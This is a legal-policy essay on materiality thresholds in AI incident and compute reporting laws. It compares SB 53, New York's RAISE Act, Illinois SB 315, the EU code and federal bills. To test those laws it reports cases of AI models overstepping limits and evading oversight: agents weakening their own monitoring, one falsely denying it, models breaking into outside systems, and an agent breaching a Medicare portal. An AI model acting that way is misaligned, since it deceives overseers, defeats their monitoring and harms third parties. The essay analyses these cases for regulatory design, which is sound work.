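# Materiality thresholds in mandatory AI incident and compute reporting

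## What does it mean to limit a disclosure rule to what is material?

A materiality threshold limits a reporting duty to material information, meaning information that would be substantially likely to affect the decision of the person the disclosure is for. The idea has long been part of fraud law, and in the United States it shapes much of what public companies must tell their shareholders. Legislators now writing reporting duties for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models have to decide whether to use this threshold. The main alternative is a complete-answer rule, which requires a company to answer every question it receives, whether or not it thinks the answer matters.

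Suppose an AI company is testing a new model before release by having it fix a software fault. In one run out of several thousand, the model switches off the program that records its commands, fixes the fault, and switches the recorder back on. Nobody loses any data, and the test computer has no connection to the outside world.

Suppose a company's model turns off its own monitoring during testing, and no harm follows. Under one law, the company must report the event to a state agency if it is material. Its safety staff and lawyers meet and disagree about whether it is, because the event caused no harm but the agency would presumably want to know about it. Under another law, the company must answer forty questions from the agency every quarter. One is whether any model interfered with monitoring during testing, and the company can answer yes without deciding whether the event was material.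 But it must also report how many people work on its testing team, and quite possibly no one at the agency will read that answer.

### Three places for a limit

A reporting law can set limits in three places. The coverage threshold decides which companies or models must report at all. The trigger is the event or fact that starts a duty to report. The content rule decides what the report must contain. The first imaginary law has a trigger that is hard to meet and, as described, no content rule. The second has almost no trigger, since reports are simply due on set dates, but it has an extensive content rule. Neither description mentions a coverage threshold, which may matter more than the other two limits to a company with twelve employees.

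The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains both kinds of limit. Its coverage threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and some of the duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature's stated reason was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This test does not depend on whether a particular fact is important.

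A "critical safety incident" triggers an incident report, and SB 53 lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The recorder incident could qualify only under this fourth kind, as could any other near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Whether a near miss must be reported therefore depends partly on the word "materially", which the act's list of definitions does not explain.

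Once a developer has to report an incident, the rule on what the report must contain is also a complete-answer rule, though a very short one. California's Office of Emergency Services collects the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can't leave out the date even if it thinks the date is unimportant.

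A disclosure rule can require a company to report an event without anyone judging whether it is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes Form 8-K, which US public companies use to announce major events to investors under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. A bankruptcy automatically triggers a filing, while a cyberattack triggers one only if the company judges it material.

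Legislators can set different levels of strictness for who must report, what triggers a report, and what the report must contain. A law could cover five companies and require a report of every near miss, but ask for only one paragraph each time. It could also cover five hundred companies and require a report only after a death, but then demand detailed answers to a long list of questions. A statute can often combine a materiality threshold with a requirement for complete answers, because the first usually determines when a report is due and the second what it must contain. The two conflict only when they would govern the same step, such as when a company that has been asked forty questions wants to leave twenty blank as immaterial.

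### The reasonable shareholder

US securities lawyers trace their test of materiality to a takeover dispute. In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending a sale of TSC to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts including that National's president now chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, applying a broad test under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

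In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test of whether a reasonable shareholder might think a fact important. That threshold was too low because "might" covers anything barely possible. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have carried real weight or, in the phrase lawyers still use, significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

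The Court reasoned that doubts about importance should be resolved in favour of the shareholders, because management writes the statement and controls what goes into it. But it also worried that liability for a missing fact can be so large that frightened managers may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court cited no study for this prediction. People who want materiality limits in AI law make much the same argument today about overloading a regulator.

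Under the "total mix" standard, the importance of a fact depends partly on what the reader already knows. The statement already disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees, and the fact that nobody else held more than 10%, so the justices could not call the omitted chairmanship obviously important. They added that the statement would have been unquestionably misleading if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees.

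Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. Basic Incorporated held merger talks from 1976 onwards, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, and then accepted an offer of $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks should not count as material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). The majority reasoned that a rule treating any single fact as decisive would cover too much or too little, and that making decisions easier for managers did not justify it.

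The Court instead adopted a balancing test that an appeals court had devised earlier. Under this test, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable it is and how large it would be, "in light of the totality of the company activity". A takeover effectively ends a small company's existence, so even early, uncertain talks can be material.

Some arithmetic shows how the balance behaves, though the Court never told anyone to multiply. Say a developer sees a 1% chance that a flaw in its model will cause a loss of $1 billion, and a 30% chance that an outage will cost it $5 million. The expected losses are:

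- flaw: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million
- outage: 0.30 × $5 million = $1.5 million

The unlikely event has an expected loss almost seven times that of the likely one, and a company that reported only what it expected to happen would report neither. But this result depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the company's engineers put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss from the flaw drops to $1 million and the order reverses, with the two equal at 0.15%. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the odds of a new kind of failure that precisely, and the company making the estimate is the one that would have to report. The company's size also matters. A loss of $1 billion would ruin a small developer but do limited damage to a very large one, so the same flaw could be material at the first and arguably not at the second. That difference makes sense for someone deciding whether to hold the shares,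 but much less for someone who lives near the power station that the flaw might switch off.

Basic also argued that merger talks need secrecy. The Court answered that the need for secrecy affects whether and when a company has a duty to speak, but not whether a fact is important. Similarly, an AI developer may be right to object that a report would expose trade secrets or a security hole, but that doesn't make the information immaterial. SB 53 addresses these concerns separately by letting developers redact the documents they publish.

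### Material to whom?

Every materiality test depends on who receives the information. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court said that materiality looks to the effect on "the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". The recipient in that case was Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, which had paid a clinic for counselling by staff who allegedly lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that the government's label for a requirement does not settle whether it is material. If officials knowingly keep paying despite a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach is immaterial, whatever the contract says. Government lawyers had accepted at the hearing that, on their view, a health contractor could commit fraud by not mentioning its foreign-made staplers, and the justices thought this went much too far.

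*Escobar* interprets one statute on false claims for government money, so it doesn't bind a state that is drafting an AI law. Its reasoning would still cause problems for a new AI regulator, because a court that looks at how the recipient of a disclosure usually behaves will find very little evidence from an office in its first year.

Investors and safety regulators make different decisions, so the same event can matter greatly to one and not at all to the other. Strauss and colleagues propose a "materiality-first" regime for AI that would inform investors through a new AI-incident item on Form 8-K. A company would file when an incident had a meaningful effect on its business, such as when a model misprices loans, an outage interrupts service, or a product suddenly loses access to another company's model on which it depends. They see it as a strength that investors, courts and boards already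 understand this language, and they are probably right. But when the model switched off its recorder, its developer lost no money, so the incident would most likely go unreported under their test. A safety agency might find that incident the most interesting event of the quarter, but it would have little use for news that the developer had lost a large customer.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial ventures such as licensing deals, and risks rarely appeared. Of the filings with enough text for a language model to classify, two-thirds were positive in tone. This is weak evidence against materiality rules as such, because the form had no item for AI incidents and the most common heading was a voluntary one. The filings mostly show what companies disclose about AI without specific requirements.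 They do suggest that investor disclosure in its current form won't produce safety reports as a by-product. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private companies at the time, so these filing duties didn't apply to them, and the proposal includes changes to securities law to cover such companies.

The test is also harder for a company to apply when it reports to regulators instead of investors. A company can work out the total mix of information available to its shareholders, since most of it is public, but not the mix available to a safety agency that receives confidential reports from several developers. An incident may look like a curiosity to the company that had it. But if the agency already has four similar reports, it would see a pattern, and the fifth would be material in the sense used in *TSC*, though the company would have no way of knowing that.

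The U.S. Department of Justice's *911. Materiality*, an archived page for federal prosecutors, distinguishes relevant statements, which relate to the issue, from material ones, which have some weight in deciding it. A regulator writing disclosure questions can choose relevant topics in advance, but it often can't know which answers will be material until it sees them. For example, a "yes" to one question may change the agency's plans for the month, while a "no" may change nothing.

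### Who decides, and when

The company applies a materiality test first, usually within days and with the best knowledge of the facts. A regulator or a court may review the decision later. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said this review requires "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer, which a jury or trial judge ordinarily makes. This review can be slow. TSC's shareholders received their statement in November 1969, and in June 1976 the justices sent the case back without settling whether the missing facts were material. By comparison, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it.

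Review also depends on someone discovering the omission. In securities cases, a fall in the share price often reveals it. A near miss inside an AI laboratory does not affect a share price, and if staff decide it was immaterial, outsiders may have no sign that it happened. Even honest staff can make that decision wrongly. A complete-answer rule leaves the company less to decide, although someone still has to judge whether switching off a recorder for a few seconds counts as "interfering with monitoring".

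### Silence, half-truths and lies

US law treats a company that discloses nothing about a matter differently from one that discloses only part of it. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored, among other things, a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents, and its shares fell by around 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage. An SEC rule required companies to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on their results. Investors sued for fraud, arguing that breaking this rule was enough to support their claim.

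The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). The antifraud rule that the investors relied on covers lies and half-truths, which are statements made misleading by what they leave out. It does not cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing and its silence has no particular meaning. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert. Silence can still be unlawful if another law creates a duty to speak. Congress made companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement that they file before selling shares, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. But the antifraud rule does not require a company to disclose a fact just because it is material.

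If the law requires an AI developer to report only material events, the absence of a report could mean that nothing happened, or that something happened and the company thought it minor. If the agency instead asks the company a specific question, a blank is a visible failure to answer, and a "no" is a statement that can be false. An answer such as "one brief logging interruption during testing" would be a half-truth if the model itself had caused the interruption.

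Materiality also appears in laws against false statements. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That wording limits what the state can punish, but it doesn't reduce what the developer has to report. Securities fraud law has a similar limit. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a false statement is not enough for liability if the fact it misrepresents is insignificant. Legislators can also leave this limit out. In *US v Wells*, the Court held that the statute on lying to federally insured banks makes it a crime to do so knowingly, even when the lie is immaterial.

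A legislature could thus require answers to all forty questions and punish either only material falsehoods or every knowing falsehood. A developer that deliberately overstated its testing team by two people in reply to question 31 would probably escape punishment under the first rule but not the second, though both would require it to answer the question.

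## Which AI incidents must developers report now?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only California's, SB 53, is in force so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) has its own rules, which already apply to most of the same companies. Members of Congress have proposed several federal versions, but none had become law by early December 2026.

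### What counts as a critical safety incident

California wrote its definition first, and the other two states copied it word for word. The codified text of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, has four triggers:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
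- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The same list appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

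The reporting triggers for model weights and for loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. They set no minimum, so one broken wrist is enough. If thieves copy a complete frontier model and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. The theft would become reportable only once it led to an injury, which might happen a year later in another country, and the developer might never hear of it.

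The trigger for catastrophic harm depends on a separate definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

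The wording leaves unclear how much harm must occur before an incident is reportable. Suppose a model helps someone build a weapon that could have killed thousands of people, and the weapon kills three. On one reading, the risk materialised when the weapon went off, and the three deaths are harm resulting from it. On another, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. The wording fits both readings, and the developer would have to choose between them within days of the deaths.

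The deception trigger is the only one that a near miss could meet, and it is also the hardest to apply. A developer has to make three nested judgements of materiality, because the trigger itself uses the word "materially" and the definition of catastrophic risk requires a "material risk" that the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The trigger also requires deception, so it would not cover a model that openly switched off its monitoring, however dangerous that was.

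All three states also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule adds no reportable events, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

None of these laws has a general materiality threshold like the one in securities law. Instead, legislators limited what must be reported by listing specific triggers. For three of the four triggers, a developer mostly has to find out whether somebody was hurt, which is much easier than judging whether a fact is important. For the fourth, deception, the developer still has to make that harder judgment.

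### Deadlines, contents and fines

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted the same deadline and wanted to require a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and to include incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened. Illinois also chose a 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened.

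The difference in wording may matter more than the difference in days. Say a worker dies at a factory where a frontier model runs some of the machines. The developer's engineers have good reason to think the model did not stop when commanded, but they need a month to prove it. In New York and Illinois, the developer would have 72 hours to report. In California, it could argue that it had discovered a death but not yet a critical safety incident, so the 15 days had not begun.

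The required reports are short. California's form has four items, with no separate item for the cause, the number of people affected or what the developer has done since. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", so follow-up is voluntary. New York uses the same four items. Illinois also includes all four on its form, but its clause on what a developer's report must include omits the item about internal use, which looks like a drafting error.

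New York's list could grow. The amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the office can write its own rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that New York's Department of Financial Services has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so a longer form is a real possibility.

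All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Each will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, and California's first is due from 1 January 2027. Until then, there is no official count of the incidents developers have reported under SB 53.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause in SB 53 mentions only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), quotes the clause as setting fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's clause also covers only large developers, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report would be breaking the law in both states, but these clauses set no fine for it.

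Illinois has the newest of the three laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Many of its duties, including annual outside audits, begin only in 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so it should apply when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Reports that come due on a date

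Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. California receives these summaries through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In California a developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by saying so in writing, but New York's office and Illinois's agency must agree to the change.

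This is the closest state law comes to a complete-answer rule, but the statutes do not list what an assessment must cover or what a summary must include. The state could learn of a near miss inside the laboratory this way without anyone deciding that it "materially increased" a catastrophic risk, but only if the company's assessment covered the near miss and the summary included it.

SB 53 bans materially false statements, as the other two laws do, which gives the state some control over these summaries. The ban covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. If a summary described nineteen successful tests at length but left out a twentieth in which the model evaded its monitoring, it could well be misleading in the same way as a half-truth under securities law. It would be harder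 to challenge a summary that said very little about any test.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

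According to Kodama and Chen, the code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the European AI Office.

The European list is broader than the American one in some ways. It has no floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and it counts theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach. Developers must therefore report such a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt, which California does not require. But the European list has no category for deception or for near misses that involved no harm or breach. Every category except death also uses the word "serious", which leaves the company to make a judgement much like one about materiality.

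A European report must contain far more than a Californian one. The company must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events, note any patterns from its monitoring of models in use, and list the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

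### What Congress has proposed

Federal legislators started from the state definition but dropped its injury requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, but it also left out models that deceive their developers. The two then split the draft into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill restored the deception trigger, including its requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

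The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any loss of control, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened. The bill does not define loss of control. The state laws don't either, but they cover it only when it causes death or injury, which excludes nearly every doubtful case. Without that condition, developers and officials would have to decide what "control" means for a program that works unsupervised for hours. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder has in some sense escaped its user's control, but presumably nobody wants developers to have to report that to the federal government.

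The July bill keeps the report short but lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security add items by regulation. Unlike the states' rules, its rule on false statements covers knowing inaccuracies whether or not they are material, but it applies only to the public reports that accompany a new model, not to incident reports. The bill would also have replaced much of the state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a ban on new state incident-reporting obligations that targets SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 by name.

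The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes a good deal further. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, the date given in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models it covers. Their developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

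- behaviour that shows a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of weights, or an attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to move its weights out
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
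- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety
- near misses

A capability can count as an incident even if nothing has happened. If a routine test shows that a model is much better at breaking into networks than the last one, the developer could have to report this to the government within a week. The bill limits this requirement with the words "materially" and "serious risks", so reporting again depends on a judgement about importance. That judgement now concerns what the model could do rather than what it did. The item about evasive behaviour has no such limiting words.

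The near-miss item covers an incident that was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was avoided only because of something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck or an incompetent user. If a model gives real help with an attack and the user loses interest, the developer has to report it. If the developer's own filter blocks the answer, this item does not apply. That probably spares companies from reporting thousands of blocked requests, but the government can't distinguish a filter that worked only at its last chance from one that worked easily.

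*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that had been put forward by 4 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used. If a model switched off its monitoring while an evaluator was on site, the evaluator would not have to rely on the company's view of whether the event was material.

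The congressional proposals "have yet to become law", according to Tam's late-November legal commentary, *United States*. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and called the process frustratingly slow (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which would have developers report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

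| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Four critical safety incidents, three of which need actual harm | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, short statement, whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same four | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same four items | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
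| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same four | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Date, why it qualifies, short statement | Not set in the reporting section |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Death, other serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type | European AI Office | Root cause, chain of events, patterns, corrective measures | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
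| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, deception | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date, why it qualifies, whether internal use was involved, items added by regulation | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evasive behaviour, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | Description, date of discovery, known causes, implications for security and safety | $2 million per violation per day |

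The state laws cover few companies, have few triggers and require only a few lines of text. The European code also covers few companies, but its triggers are somewhat wider and it calls for a proper investigation. Moran's bill lets an official decide who is covered and sets very wide triggers. Three events from 2026 show what these choices mean in practice.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

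SB 53 was in force at the time, but on the public facts OpenAI had nothing to report under it. Nobody took any model weights. Losing control of the agent would be reportable only if it caused injury, and no injury has been reported. The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a possible cause of catastrophe, but the effects here were minor, far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts observed in November that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory had come near that scale. The deception trigger applies only when a model deceives its own developer, and the published account concerns a breach of someone else's system. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same wording.

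The July FRONTIER Act might have covered the incident as a loss of control, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether an agent that enters a system without authorisation is out of control. Moran's bill covers the incident much more clearly, because the bill lists obtaining unauthorised access to systems and does not require harm. In Europe, the most likely category is a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI would have to decide whether a breach with minor effects was serious and whether one in Australia counted.

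Even a reportable incident might not have led anyone to warn Australia. The developer must report to its regulator, not to the victim. California's officials may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments.

### Break-ins during security tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

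The lack of deception settles the question under the state laws, because the only trigger that can apply without harm requires deception. The others require an injury or a catastrophe, so real intrusions into four outside parties' systems are not enough. The exception for tests is therefore irrelevant here. If there had been some concealment, a developer might have invoked it, but it would probably have failed because it covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and these were tests of hacking.

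Under the July FRONTIER Act, whether the incident had to be reported again depends on whether it counts as loss of control. Anthropic could have argued that the models were doing the task it had set them, but in the wrong place because of Anthropic's own mistake. An official could have replied that a developer whose model is inside someone else's network has plainly lost control of it. Both arguments seem reasonable.

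Moran's bill has a more detailed exception for tests. It excludes behaviour elicited only by a purpose-built evaluation, provided that the model was not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. A developer that has itself called the behaviour reckless and misaligned would struggle to meet that last condition, even though the tests were meant to produce break-ins. The item on cyber capabilities could also apply, whether or not the exception did, because these models had just got into real systems.

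The incidents may fall under the European category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. But some lawyers say the AI Act does not cover such tests because of its research exemption, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission seems to disagree, or at least wants to find out. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

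### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

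These cases are the closest to the deception trigger, but its wording applies to them differently. The agent that did not lie falls outside the trigger, which requires "deceptive techniques", because misreading an instruction isn't one. The other agent lied, but only after the monitoring had been weakened. OpenAI could therefore argue that the lie was not used to subvert monitoring, as the statute requires. However, a false denial helps to keep the monitoring weak because it delays the repair.

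OpenAI would then have to ask whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent was merely too persistent, it probably did not. If the agent was willing to disable oversight and lie about it, the same tendency in a more capable model is close to what legislators were worried about. OpenAI did not know which explanation was right. The reasonable-belief rule in New York and Illinois would lower the proof required, but it wouldn't help much here, because the company knew exactly what the agent had done and was unsure how much it mattered.

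The July FRONTIER Act has the same deception trigger, with loss of control as an alternative. Nothing on the European list fits, since no one was harmed and no outsider broke in. Moran's bill would cover the false denial as deception of an operator. It would probably cover the weakened monitoring too, but it refers to behaviour showing that a model is "attempting" to evade oversight. A company could argue that an agent that thought it had permission was not attempting to evade oversight.

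If the agents were working inside OpenAI, both cases could also have appeared in the quarterly summary of internal-use risk if the company's assessment discussed them, which SB 53 does not require. Incident reports to California are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing. If it decided that the risk had not materially increased, it did not have to report either case, and state officials could read about them only because the company chose to publish them.

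## What must developers report about computing power?

OpenAI knew what its agents had done to the company's monitoring but could still have been unsure whether it had to report the incident. A compute threshold mostly avoids that problem. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, so it can estimate the number of operations beforehand and keep count until the run ends. It can tell whether the total will pass 10^26 without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Incident rules can set thresholds for injuries and dollars, but there is no unit for how worrying a model's lie is, so legislators used words like "materially".

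Laws can use compute to determine who must report, and they can also require developers to report the compute itself. California, New York and Illinois use it only to determine who reports, so a company whose model passes 10^26 operations doesn't have to tell the state how much compute the model took. No federal rule in force requires this either. The EU goes further by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes a lower threshold, and to keep records of the compute and energy they used.

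### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the operations that each parameter requires for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

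Take a model with 400 billion parameters:

- with 40 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25
- with 42 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26

The second run uses 5% more text than the first, and users would probably struggle to tell the two models apart, but only the second run passes the American threshold. That threshold falls at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so a developer that wanted to stay below it could stop at 41 trillion and lose very little. With a fixed number, developers can't decide for themselves whether a given run counts, but they can still plan a run that stays below the threshold.

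The result also depends on what counts as an operation. The US Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If it had counted them as one, the larger run would have come to about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.

Regulators have also set a threshold for computing clusters, which are large groups of connected chips. In the US, it is usually 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum. Real clusters run well below the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data, and at 40% of the maximum the same run would take 29 days. At that rate, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than three days. A regulator that wants to know about a training run before it finishes therefore has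 to ask developers about the runs they plan.

### The 2023 order and the rule that followed

President Biden introduced both American figures in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order covered "dual-use foundation models", a category defined partly by judgement. It included models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A developer could have disputed whether its model fitted that description. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

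For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the interim threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The difference reflected the fact that the same amount of compute can matter much more in one field than another.

Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held the model weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a cluster above 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify precisely what these reports had to contain. They proposed that developers describe the compute, data,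 architecture and training methods of current and upcoming runs. Only governments would receive this information, because it is commercially sensitive. Like a materiality test, their categories were meant to help officials make decisions, but the designers of the reporting system would choose what mattered, rather than each company.

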